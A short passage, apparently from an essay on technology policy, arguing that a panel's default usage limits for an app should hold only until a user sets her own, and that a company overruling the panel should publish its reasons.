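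A panel also can't resolve the conflict between one person's preferences. Allcott and colleagues found that overuse varies widely from person to person, so no single default will suit everyone. The panel's choice should therefore apply only until a user makes her own, and the service should ask her at a calm moment whether she wants to make one. If the company overruled the panel, it should have to publish its reasons, including any expected effect on time spent.
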